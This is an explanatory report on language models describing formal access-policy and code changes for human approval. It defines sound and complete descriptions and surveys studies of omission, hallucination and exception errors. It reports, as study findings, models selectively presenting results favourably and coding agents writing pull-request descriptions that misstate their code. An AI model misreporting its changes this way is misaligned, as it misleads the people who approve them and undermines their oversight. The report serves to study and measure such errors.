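# When language models translate formal policy changes into prose for human approval

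## What is a person asked to approve when a model describes a rule change?

In computer security and administration, a policy is a set of formal rules that a machine applies to decide which requests to allow. Hospitals use policies to control who can open patient records, benefits offices use them to decide who qualifies, and companies use them to limit what their software may do with customers' money. Many organisations require a person to approve each change. Because the rules are written in a code-like notation that is hard to read, software makers now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to describe proposed changes in ordinary prose. The approver reads the prose and consents to the change, and the machine then enforces the formal rule.

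The approver reads a model's description of a rule change, but the system enforces the rule itself. If the two differ, the organisation gets a rule the approver did not agree to, and the system raises no alert because it is working as configured. Similar mismatches occurred before language models. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) cites cloud misconfigurations that exposed customer data at Dow Jones, Verizon and Microsoft. The systems behaved as specified, but the specifications did not match what the administrators believed they had written. A model-written description adds another point at which people can misunderstand what a rule does.

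### From proposal to enforcement

The arrangement has five steps.

1. A person or a program proposes a change to the policy.
2. A rule engine, the software that stores and applies the rules, validates the proposal.
3. A language model writes a description, the prose about the change that the approver will read.
4. The approver, whose consent puts the change into force, accepts or rejects it.
5. The engine applies the new policy to every request that arrives. A request is one concrete case: who wants to do what, to which resource, under which conditions.

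Validation and enforcement are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. For example, the engine for Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), reaches the same decision on identical requests whatever the order of the rules, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. Cedar's analysis software turns each policy into a mathematical formula and looks for logical mistakes. It catches a rule that can never allow anything because it requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once, and a rule that allows everything because it covers both orders of 100 or more and orders of fewer than 100.

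Such checks cannot show whether a rule matches its author's intention. According to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a guide to a newer policy language, validation can establish that a policy is well formed and refers to real tools, but a person must judge whether it means what its author meant. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, which covers a product that tests chatbot answers against company rules, similarly warns that the step in which models translate prose into logic "may contain errors", but says that the mathematical step after it is sound if the translation is correct.

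The system validates and applies a rule mechanically, but the description and approval that come between those steps are not guaranteed to be reliable. A model can word the same change differently on two runs, and either version can be wrong. The approver can misread a correct description or approve it without checking. The person's consent depends on these two steps, and the reliability of the mechanical steps does not make them any more reliable. If a validated rule has a wrong description, the rule is still valid and the engine will apply it without fail.

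Designers of these systems have mostly tried to keep the model out of the decision. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rule engines, treats everything a model writes as data that the engine must never execute unchecked. When a model drafts a rule, a checker tries the draft in a copy of the system, runs test cases and reports which decisions would change. A draft that passes becomes "adoptable", which is only a recommendation to a person. The paper also requires the system to reject prose explanations that add facts missing from the rules' own proof.

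Windley (2025), in *Policy Authoring and Analysis with AI*, uses the model's explanation to check the policy itself. Windley has the model restate a decision as if to a product manager, and treats a surprising answer as a sign that the policy needs a closer look. This works when the explanation is accurate, but an inaccurate one may surprise or reassure the reader only because the model made a mistake.

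### What current systems put in front of the approver

Microsoft's version comes closest to the five steps. Conditional Access policies in Entra, its service for managing identities and sign-ins, can require a second proof of identity at sign-in, for example. An AI agent looks for gaps and overlaps in these policies and suggests changes. Microsoft says the agent changes no existing policy without an administrator's explicit approval and creates new policies in "report-only" mode, which lets administrators judge their impact before enforcing them.

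Microsoft's *How to review and apply suggestions from the Conditional Access optimization agent* describes what the administrator sees. A high-level description appears at the top of the page, above the policy's settings. Another view lists every setting that would change and shows the whole policy in JSON, a structured text format, with the changes highlighted. The administrator can also view a graph of the likely impact, open a sample of the affected sign-ins from it, and read a prose summary of how the agent arrived at its suggestion. If a change affects users or applications, the administrator can download a list of them.

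Together, these give the administrator a good deal of evidence. The list and the highlighting compare settings, while the graph draws on recorded sign-ins and so omits cases that have not yet come up. The administrator can also apply the suggestion from the page with the description at the top, without opening the view of the exact changes. Microsoft is extending this approach with an Identity Risk Reduction Agent, which recommends Conditional Access policies together with evidence and also leaves approval to administrators. Microsoft (2026) listed the agent as a public preview in its December update.

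AWS works in the opposite direction, from prose to rule. Its Policy product, which controls which tools an AI agent may use, has been generally available since March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). An administrator writes a rule in English, a model translates it into Cedar, and the analysis software checks the result. With Dogwood, the newer language, each generated rule appears beside the sentence it came from, so the reviewer can compare the two. A reviewer who cannot read the rule is still in the same position as Microsoft's administrator, approving a sentence in the hope that the code matches it.

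AWS offers a "fidelity report" for its Automated Reasoning checks, which test chatbot answers. The report is meant for subject experts who do not read formal logic. It splits the source document into numbered statements and links each one to the rules based on it. It also gives two scores between 0 and 1. Coverage measures how much of the document the rules represent, and accuracy measures how closely they match it. According to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinitionRule*, a stored rule has one field for the formal expression and another for a human-readable form, so an expert who reads only the human-readable form does not see the formal logic.

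A preview feature in Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, adds advice to the description. Microsoft's *Use the Change Review Agent* describes a page that shows a suggested action (approve, reject, or get more information), a summary of the reasons, and the factors considered. The agent reviews scripts, so it is related to the policy systems but isn't one of them. The administrator also makes the final decision here.

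### How allow rules, deny rules and exceptions combine

To judge any of these descriptions, a person has to know how rules combine. Cedar and the policy language of AWS's cloud services both refuse a request unless a rule allows it, and a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. Vatsa and colleagues state this formally. A request consists of a principal (whoever is asking), an action, a resource and an environment (the circumstances of the request). A policy allows a request if and only if at least one of its rules allows it and none of its rules denies it.

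In Cedar, a rule can include an "unless" clause that switches it off for certain cases. One of AWS's examples allows bulk discounts for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order contains limited-edition or seasonal products. Windley lists three ways to create an exception like this: add a deny rule, narrow the conditions of the allow rule, or write an "unless" clause. The three edits look quite different on a screen that highlights changed lines, even when they change the same decisions.

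A description can be correct about one rule but wrong about the policy, because deny rules override allow rules. In an example from AWS, one rule allows gold customers refunds under $100, while another denies gold and platinum customers any refund under $500. "Gold customers can get refunds below $100" is a fair paraphrase of the first rule, but under the whole policy no gold customer can get such a refund. A description of a change therefore has to cover what the complete policy will do, and a model that has seen only the edited rule cannot describe that.

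### The effect of a change

The allowed set of a policy is the set of all requests that the policy allows. Write *O* for the allowed set of the old policy and *N* for that of the new one. Two further sets capture everything the change does:

- the newly allowed set, *N* \ *O*: requests that the new policy allows and the old one did not;
- the newly refused set, *O* \ *N*: requests that the old policy allowed and the new one does not.

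The effect of a rule change consists of two sets: the requests it newly allows and the requests it newly denies. If both are empty, the two policies are equivalent, even if they look different. If only the first set has members, the new policy is more permissive, and if only the second does, it is stricter. If both have members, the change grants some access and removes some, so a single word like "tightens" cannot describe it.

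An edit that looks like a restriction can make a rule more permissive. In an example from AWS, a rule gives a discount on orders of 50 or more units, except for limited-edition products. The edit adds a condition that limits this exception to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 units of a limited-edition product, which didn't qualify before, now gets the discount. AWS's software reports the discount action as "More permissive" and the refund action, which the edit didn't change, as "Equivalent".

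A small invented case makes the sets easy to count. A hospital has three roles (nurse, doctor, contractor), two actions on records (read, export) and five wards (A to E), which makes 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 possible requests. In simplified notation, the old policy is one rule:

```
allow  nurse or doctor,  read,  any ward
```

The proposed policy has two:

```
allow  any role,    any action,  any ward
deny   contractor,  any action,  any ward   unless ward = A
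```

| Role and action | Old policy allows | New policy allows | Newly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, read | wards A–E | wards A–E | 0 |
| Nurse, export | none | wards A–E | 5 |
| Doctor, read | wards A–E | wards A–E | 0 |
| Doctor, export | none | wards A–E | 5 |
| Contractor, read | none | ward A | 1 |
| Contractor, export | none | ward A | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 22 | 12 |

The newly allowed set has 12 members. The newly refused set is empty, since the new policy still allows all ten of the old reads.

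Ten of the 12 changes are exports by nurses and doctors, but the new rules don't contain the words "nurse", "doctor" or "export". The only role they name is contractor, and the only ward is A. A summary that follows the wording of the rules will naturally focus on contractors and ward A, which account for two of the 12 changes.

### Sound, complete and faithful descriptions

A description can fail by stating changes that will not happen or by leaving out changes that will. Logicians distinguish these as failures of soundness and completeness. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines both properties for a formula that a model produces from a person's request. The formula is sound if it admits only behaviours the person intended, complete if it admits every behaviour the person intended, and correct if it is both. In that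 setting, the formula is judged against the person's intention. For an approver, the prose is judged against the rule's real effect, because the machine will enforce the rule.

Let *S* be the set of changes that a description states, each one a request together with its direction (newly allowed or newly refused), and let *E* be the real effect of the change, written the same way. Then:

- the description is sound if *S* ⊆ *E*, so that every stated change is real;
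- it is complete if *E* ⊆ *S*, so that it states every real change;
- it is faithful if *S* = *E*.

A description tells the approver what a rule change does only if it is both sound and complete. Either property is easy to achieve alone. An empty description is sound because it states nothing false, and a notice that every outcome will flip is complete because it covers all the real changes, along with many that won't happen.

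Four descriptions of the hospital's change illustrate the definitions. The counts are based on the assumptions that a sentence that names no ward covers all five, and that the ten reads the old policy already allowed do not count as stated changes.

| Description | Changes stated | Of these, real | Real changes missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Contractors can now read ward A records." | 1 | 1 | 11 | sound, incomplete |
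| "Contractors can now read and export records." | 10 | 2 | 10 | neither |
| "Everyone can now read and export all records." | 20 | 12 | 0 | complete, unsound |
| The wording below | 12 | 12 | 0 | faithful |

A faithful wording takes three sentences: "Nurses and doctors, who could already read records in all five wards, can now export them too. Contractors, who had no access, can now read and export records in ward A only. Nobody loses any access." The first sentence covers ten changes, the second covers two, and the third means that no requests are newly refused.

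The first description in the table is the most troublesome of the four. It is true, so a reviewer who checks it against the new policy will find nothing to correct. But someone who is told of one change will reasonably assume it is the only one, and will unknowingly approve bulk export by the entire clinical staff. Checking each sentence of a description against the rule can show that the description is sound, but checking that it is complete requires starting from the change's effect and looking for each part of that effect in the description.

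Even a faithful description, one that states exactly the right changes, can sway the reader through order and emphasis. A later section discusses this problem.

### Why ordinary language often fixes no exact set

A description often doesn't state a definite set of changes, although the definitions assume that it does. Dai and colleagues assume that every text has an exact meaning, which for ambiguous text is the one its author has in mind. They add that no program can check a formula against that meaning, because only the author knows it. For a description, the approver's reading is the one that matters, and two approvers may read the same sentence differently.

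AWS's guide to Dogwood gives useful examples for people who write rules in English. They need a phrase like "within the past 30 minutes" because "recently" has no formal translation. "No more than three transfers per hour" could describe two different policies, one limiting each caller and the other limiting each account. An author who writes "more than three" but means "at least three" lets one extra action through, and that is often the action the author wanted to block. A cap on the amount "transferred" in the past 12 hours could include or exclude blocked and failed attempts. AWS's model counted every attempt, which the guide calls the safer reading.

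In other cases the sentence sounds precise, but the rule behind it contains a detail no reader would guess. One of the guide's rules, as written in English, rejects any dispute filing whose description contains a Social Security number. In practice, the engine refuses a filing when a detection service reports a confidence of at least 0.2 that such a number is present. The author gave no threshold, so the model used the default. Another rule caps refunds at $2,500, but it compares the refund amount with a number that has no unit. If the refund tool counted in cents, the cap would be $25, and the English sentence would still say $2,500.

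Even AWS's own English paraphrase of its bulk-discount rule is ambiguous. It describes the discount as applying "except for limited edition or seasonal special products", so a customer with 60 ordinary items and one limited-edition item might expect the discount on the 60. Under the rule, however, one such product disqualifies the whole order.

Small words such as "now" can make a description of a change ambiguous. "Nurses can now read and export records" may mean that both abilities are new, or that nurses will have both from now on. At the hospital, the first reading is false because nurses could already read records. A description that does not mention doctors is also ambiguous, because it may mean that nothing changes for them or that the writer left them out.

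AWS concludes that natural language is too ambiguous for security-critical infrastructure, and gives that as a reason for enforcing Cedar instead. Prose used only to get consent is still ambiguous, though a careful writer can make it less so. The faithful wording above says "all five wards" and "only", separates what nurses and doctors could already do from what is new, and states explicitly that no permissions are lost. It is longer than the loose versions, and the extra length would start to matter in a policy with hundreds of conditions.

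### Kinds of error

A description may give the general rule but leave out its exception. For the hospital, "Everyone can now read and export all records" implies eight changes that will not happen, all to contractors' requests outside ward A. When the missing exception belongs to a deny rule, the description hides real changes instead. "Contractors remain blocked" hides two by leaving out "unless ward = A".

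A description with widened scope covers more people, actions or resources than the rule does. For example, "Contractors can now read and export records" leaves out the ward. Vatsa and colleagues describe the same confusion in rules that models write from English. A model asked to let developers read project files might give them access to everything whose name begins with "project-" when the intended folder was "project-data/". A request that mentions storage for logs and backups might produce a rule for any storage whose name contains "log" or "backup". When a model describes an existing rule, the error is in the prose instead, so the rule might cover one folder while the approver reads "project files".

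Reversed direction means that the text presents a loosening as a tightening, or vice versa. This error is easy to make with deny rules. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician's storage policy denies all access, and the musician edits the deny rule to exempt the songs and lyrics in two folders. Every changed line is inside a rule marked "Deny", but the edit opens those files to the public. The hospital's change carries the same risk, since a model given the new text could report that the change "adds a restriction on contractors". The new rules do contain such a restriction, but contractors previously had no access, and the change gives them some.

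A test that looks for the decision word in a model's reply will not catch a reversal. Handschuh and colleagues warn that a search for "admitted" also succeeds on "not admitted".

A description can leave out a real change (an omitted change) or state one that is not real (an invented change). Both errors can follow from the slips above or occur without them. A model can leave out the nurses' exports because the rule does not name nurses. It can also write that contractors "can no longer export records from wards B to E" when they never could.

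The harm from an error depends on whether the description omits or invents a change, and whether that change allows or refuses requests. If the description omits a newly allowed request, someone gains access that nobody knowingly approved. If it omits a newly refused request, people are locked out without warning, which is why Microsoft advises administrators to exclude their emergency accounts from Conditional Access policies. If it invents a refusal, the approver believes in a protection that does not exist. If it invents a permission, the worst result may be that a harmless proposal is rejected, unless the approver wanted that permission and now wrongly believes the staff have it.

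## How accurately do language models describe formal rules?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often models make these errors when they describe a policy change. The available evidence comes from studies of how well models summarise ordinary documents, explain single access policies and decide cases under rules with several layers of exceptions.

### Unsupported statements in summaries

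In research on summaries, a hallucination is a statement that the source does not support. It makes a summary unsound in the sense defined above. Vectara, a software company, has ranked models by hallucination rate since 2023. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes the company's FaithJudge ranking, in which a language model judges other models' output using examples labelled by people. The models under test summarise documents, answer questions about them and put structured data into prose. The last task is the closest to describing a rule.

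The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for 12 models, from 6.26% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a rate of 11.94%, xAI's Grok 3 had 15.26% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 16.05%. All 12 models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Vectara also runs a harder test on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using articles it keeps private.

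Models from early 2026 still wrote less faithful summaries than people did. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing its source. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness. They still scored higher when the models were prompted to reason step by step or correct their own drafts.

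On coherence, however, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers. The differences are modest, but an approver who takes smooth prose as a sign of accuracy will trust the models' text more, even though it is less accurate.

### Omissions and lost qualifications

The best counts of omissions come from medicine, where AI "scribes" draft notes from recorded consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three human audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. The paper's own survey of 565 notes from three commercial scribes found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong allergy and medication information.

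Models can leave out more when they summarize longer records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) presents software that learns from clinicians' older summaries which sentences of a hospital record matter, and flags those missing from a model's summary. Two doctors reviewed the flags for 25 hospital admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary. This average includes omissions that only one doctor confirmed, so requiring both to agree would lower it. However, the doctors reviewed only what the software had flagged, and it may have missed other omissions.

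People leave things out too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger collection, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. Some of these omissions are legitimate, because clinical notes are supposed to be selective. A description of a policy change can leave out much less, because any change it omits still takes effect.

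One kind of omission keeps the main statement but drops the condition that limited it, which in a policy means dropping an exception. In one of the clinician-written notes, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) studies the same problem in summaries of scientific papers. It counts an overgeneralisation when the model's summary has a generalised conclusion but the original text does not. Typically, the summary replaces a statement about a stated number of people with one about the whole group, as when "most patients in the trial improved" becomes "patients improve".

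Some evidence suggests that models also select facts that make results look better. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of clinical-trial summaries on a scale where 3 means fully faithful. The average for selective reporting was 2.71, which the paper interprets as a tendency to present results favourably. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had broadly similar scores. An average so close to 3 suggests the problem is mild, and a single annotator's judgement is weak evidence for it.

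Lost qualifications are hard to count because a missing condition leaves no text to inspect. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) uses 80 pairs of summaries in which only one version contains a certain fact. In 24 pairs, that fact is a qualification. The researchers removed the facts on purpose, so the pairs don't measure how often models drop them, but they do show how easily a check can miss the loss. The best check based only on wording scored 0.640, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

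Fox and colleagues found that eight designs of model judge were all worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered content. Given a flawed note and an intact copy, the judges scored the flawed one lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it lacked a fact. A ranking that relies on a model judge will therefore reflect invented statements more reliably than missing ones. This may explain why hallucination rates are easy to find, while omission rates come mostly from studies that paid doctors to check for missing facts.

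### Rebuilding a policy from its explanation

Most research on language models and access rules is about translating prose into rules. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), for example, a model uses a text to fill in a fixed template, and a conventional program turns the template into a policy. Vatsa and colleagues also tested translation from rules into prose in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (first published in 2025). Their experiment is the most direct test so far of whether a model can explain an access policy accurately.

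The experiment used 587 policies in the AWS policy language (the 2025 version of the paper counts 580). Forty-one came from AWS user forums, and the rest are altered copies of those. Each model went through the same steps for each policy:

1. The model wrote an explanation of the policy. The prompt required enough detail for another person or model to rebuild an equivalent policy from it.
2. The same model, in a fresh session and with only the explanation to work from, wrote a new policy.
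3. A solver, which is a program that decides whether any case satisfies a set of logical conditions, searched for a request that one policy allows and the other refuses. If no such request exists, the two policies are equivalent.
4. The model explained the rebuilt policy, and software scored how similar this explanation was to the original one.
5. In a separate task, the model read the original policy and predicted the outcome of 20 requests, ten that the policy allows and ten that it refuses.

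The table gives the results for reasoning models, which are models that work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Measure | What it compares | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation consistency | the two explanations | 90.7–96.0% |
| Request prediction | the model's answers and the policy's real decisions | 59.1–67.9% |
| Equivalent reconstruction | the original policy and the rebuilt one | 36.0–93.7% |

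Grok 3 had the highest score on all three measures, but about one in 16 of its rebuilt policies differed from the original. Models without extended reasoning rebuilt 15.4% to 45.8% of the policies correctly, and many of their versions allowed requests that the original refused, or refused requests that it allowed.

The reconstruction figures in the paper's abstract, 93.7% for reasoning models and 45.8% for the others, are the best results in each group, not averages. The text gives the range for reasoning models as 86.4% to 93.7% in one sentence and 36.0% to 93.7% in another. The most likely explanation is a single outlier at 36.0%, probably Claude, since the paper singles it out for poor reconstructions despite consistent explanations.

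The predictions are the weakest result. A model that answered "refused" to every request would get ten of the 20 right, and the reasoning models averaged between 12 and 14. Grok 3 rebuilt 93.7% of the policies but correctly predicted the outcome of only 67.9% of the requests. One possible reason is that a model can list every action, resource and condition in prose and then turn the list back into code without working out what the rules do together. To predict the outcome of a request, it has to match names against patterns and let deny rules override allow rules.

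An approver needs to know what the rules do together, so the prediction scores matter more here than the reconstruction scores. Vatsa and colleagues similarly consider the models good at high-level summaries but poor at following a policy's logic. They then built a tool that computes the allowed requests first and uses a model only to simplify the result.

### Why two similar explanations can both be wrong

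The consistency scores of 90.7% to 96.0% look reassuring, but they measure resemblance between texts. A small language model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 converts each explanation into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its content. If the vectors are **a** and **b**, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

```
similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

Texts on the same subject that use similar words tend to have similar vectors. Two long explanations that differ in one "unless" clause can therefore have a similarity score almost as high as two identical ones, even though that clause may determine who can open a patient's file.

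A better similarity score would not solve a deeper problem, which is that the software compares the two explanations with each other but never with the policy. For example, the new hospital policy from the previous section lets everyone read and export all records, except that contractors have access only in ward A. Suppose the model explains it as "Everyone can read and export all records, but contractors have no access." A policy rebuilt faithfully from that sentence allows 20 requests, whereas the real policy allows 22. The model then correctly explains the rebuilt policy in the same words, so the two explanations match perfectly even though both leave out the contractors' access to ward A.

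The solver would catch this error by finding a request that only the original policy allows, in this case a contractor's request to read a ward A record. This makes reconstruction a much better test than similarity, but it tests the explanation and the rebuild together, so a failure can come from either one.

Grok 3 failed to rebuild 6.3% of policies, but this is not the share of explanations it got wrong, for two reasons. First, the model can make a mistake when rebuilding a policy from an accurate explanation. Suppose a policy is correctly explained as "Contractors can read and export records in ward A only." If the model then writes a rule that lets contractors read in ward A but omits exports, the policies differ by one request and the reconstruction fails. Second, the test is all or nothing, so a slip in one file-name pattern counts as much as a policy that opens every file to the public.

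A model can reconstruct the correct policy from a flawed explanation, so a successful reconstruction does not prove the explanation right. If the explanation is vague about what contractors can do in ward A, the model may guess "read and export" and happen to be correct, while an approver might guess differently. The model can also ignore a false remark that has no bearing on the code, such as "this policy is stricter than the last one". The rebuilt policy would still pass, but the approver would have been misinformed about whether the change made the policy stricter.

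The prompt may have made the explanations better than those in ordinary use, because it required enough detail to rebuild the policy. A two-sentence summary at the top of an approval page must omit most of that detail. The experiment also covered one policy at a time, so none of the models had to compare an old policy with a new one.

The models are old by now. The paper's text names only Grok 3, released in February 2025, and "Claude", with no version number. Vatsa and colleagues warn that models change quickly and that prompt wording affects the results. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer models. These would probably rebuild more policies, but nobody knows how many more, or whether their predictions would improve at the same rate.

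### Turning access rules into prose for managers

*Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) presents LANTERN, a system that writes the kind of text an approver might read. It is built for organisations whose written policies no longer match what their systems allow. A conventional algorithm works out rules from the logs of past access. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then turns the rules into a report for managers, who can compare it with what they intended.

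The prompt instructs Gemini to write as a cybersecurity analyst addressing business leaders. The text must sound professional and authoritative, avoid technical terms, and conclude by explaining how the policy protects assets and supports operations. These instructions make the text easier to read, but they also encourage general claims that no rule supports.

To measure accuracy, the team gave the formal rules and the finished text to another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored how well the text captured each rule. The average scores were 90.0% for a set of three rules, 96.0% for eight, 99.1% for 17, 99.8% for 22 and 99.0% for 29. Across all five sets, 69 of the 79 rules got a perfect score.

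The averages obscure the most important errors. In the three-rule set, two rules scored 100%, so the third must have scored about 70%. Gemini had wrongly merged two overlapping rules. In the eight-rule set, six rules scored 100% and one scored between 95% and 99%, so the last must have scored about 70%. An approver reading that text would get a poor account of one rule in eight, even though the set averaged 96%. The figures for the 29-rule set are slightly inconsistent, because 26 perfect scores and three of at least 95% would give an average of about 99.5%, not 99.0%.

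The paper reports no check by people, so the scores depend on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Kumar and colleagues did have their judge go through the rules one by one, which is an advantage because Fox and colleagues found that model judges catch more omissions when they receive a list of facts and look for each in turn. But even with such a list, the two methods that Fox and colleagues tested found the omission in only 24.6% and 36.9% of the flawed notes. A judge of this kind could therefore give high scores and still miss a fair number of errors.

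A check that starts from the rules also tends to overlook claims that the text adds. If Gemini wrote that "only senior staff can see confidential files" and no rule imposed that limit, every real rule could still get full marks. In this report's terms, the scores mainly measure completeness and provide little evidence of soundness.

The test material was fairly easy. The organisations were synthetic, and the algorithm looks for rules that grant the permissions recorded in the logs. The paper does not describe any deny rules with exceptions, which are the part of a policy that is easiest to misdescribe.

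### Rules with several layers of exceptions

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, focused on exceptions. They work for Aethis, a company that builds a rule engine as an alternative to letting models decide, so they had an interest in the result. They gave each model the text of the rules and the details of a case, and asked whether the person was eligible or the claim covered. This tested whether models could apply rules, not describe them, but a model that cannot apply an exception when given the full text is unlikely to explain that exception reliably.

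Of the benchmark's 225 cases, 56 concern the Life in the UK requirement for British citizenship, 43 the English-language requirement, 68 an invented law on spacecraft crews, and 58 an invented insurance policy for construction projects. The leading models got every citizenship case right in the tests the team ran. The smallest model, GPT-5-nano, got only 21 of the 43 language cases right, which matters for any product that uses a small model to save money.

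The larger models had trouble with the spacecraft law. It requires a pilot to have 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence is therefore exempt, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in all three runs. GPT-5.4 answered correctly each time. According to Simpson and colleagues, most of the models treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age.

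The team ran the tests in March 2026 and repeated some of them in April, when it also added 16 insurance cases.

| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68/68 | not retested | 56/58 | 74/74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68/68 | not tested | 74/74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61/68 | 67/68 | not tested | 74/74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62/68 | 60/68 | not tested | 72/74 |
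| GPT-5-mini | 51/68 | not retested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | not tested | not tested | 46/58 | 65/74 |

In March, the errors were systematic. Claude Opus 4.6 had failed seven cases, and when Simpson and colleagues ran each one ten more times, it got none of the 70 answers right, so asking the model again or taking a majority vote would not have helped. A prompt written to fix the problem reduced the number of eligible people the model rejected from seven to four, but also led it to accept 20 ineligible people. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 64.7%.

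By April, Claude Opus 4.6 no longer made most of its earlier errors, although the model name and prompt were unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had become slightly worse. No new version of either model had been announced. An organisation that tests a model's descriptions only once, before deployment, cannot assume that the result will still hold a month later.

The team then wrote 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 got 19 right with its default settings and all 20 when set to reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 19 right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 18. All three setups that made errors failed the same case, a claim for damage done in order to reach a defective part. The project was large enough for extra cover, but the models overlooked an earlier condition that had already excluded the claim.

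In the March tests with the ordinary prompt, every wrong answer was a refusal of something the rules allowed. Here the models made the opposite error, allowing something the rules refused, as Claude Opus 4.6 had also done 20 times under the corrective prompt. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that a model that misapplies exceptions will always err by refusing.

The study has several limitations. The engine's score of 225 out of 225 shows only that it agreed with the company's own encoding of the rules, which was also the answer key. The paper's main author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance cases, and no insurance specialist checked them. Simpson and colleagues also withdrew an earlier finding that GPT-5.4 got only seven of 11 exception cases right at a low reasoning setting. It got all 11 right when they repeated the test. They corrected a GPT-5.3 result from 27% to 64% after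 discovering that their software had cut off some of the model's answers.

The models in the study had little trouble with alternative routes to eligibility and made most of their mistakes when one exception cancelled another. The strongest models of spring 2026 handled both almost equally well on the original cases, but the gap widened slightly on the harder ones. These models read rules in English and decided one case at a time, whereas a model describing a policy change has to read code and account for every case whose outcome differs.

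### Which errors nobody has counted

Omissions and invented statements are the best-documented errors, but the counts come from medical notes and ordinary documents. A rule change gives the model a shorter and more exact source, which should make the task easier. But a small word such as "unless" can decide many outcomes, and the model has to work out the effect because it isn't written down anywhere.

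The evidence on lost exceptions is indirect. Simpson and colleagues counted wrong decisions, and Vatsa and colleagues counted rebuilt policies that differed from the originals, but neither team measured how often the models' prose omitted an exception. The evidence on widened scope is similarly limited. Vatsa and colleagues give examples of models that wrote rules for too many files, but they do not report how often an explanation covered too much. The merged rules in LANTERN are a single documented case of widened scope.

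No one seems to have measured how often models reverse the direction of a change. A model can make this error only when it compares two policies, and in each of these experiments it received only one. For the same reason, there are no figures for how often a description omits people who will lose access or presents an existing restriction as new. To measure these errors, researchers would have to give models pairs of policies, compute which requests are newly allowed or newly refused for each pair, and have people mark which of those changes the description states.

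## How often do descriptions of code changes differ from the code?

Software development has a large public stock of paired old and new formal texts, each pair with a prose summary, which policy research lacks. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to edit software. It changes the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to a project. The request contains a description and a "diff", which lists the lines added and removed. A person then decides whether to merge the change. This is the arrangement from the first section, with code in place of the rule, and it is now routine. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it.

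### A count across 23,247 pull requests

The largest study of false descriptions is by Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They took 23,247 closed requests by five agents from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub, and gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

```
score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type
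```

Scope measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks whether the change included the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The task-type part checks whether the wording fits the request's label, such as "bug fix". The team flagged 406 requests (1.7%) as highly inconsistent because they scored below 0.61.

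| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

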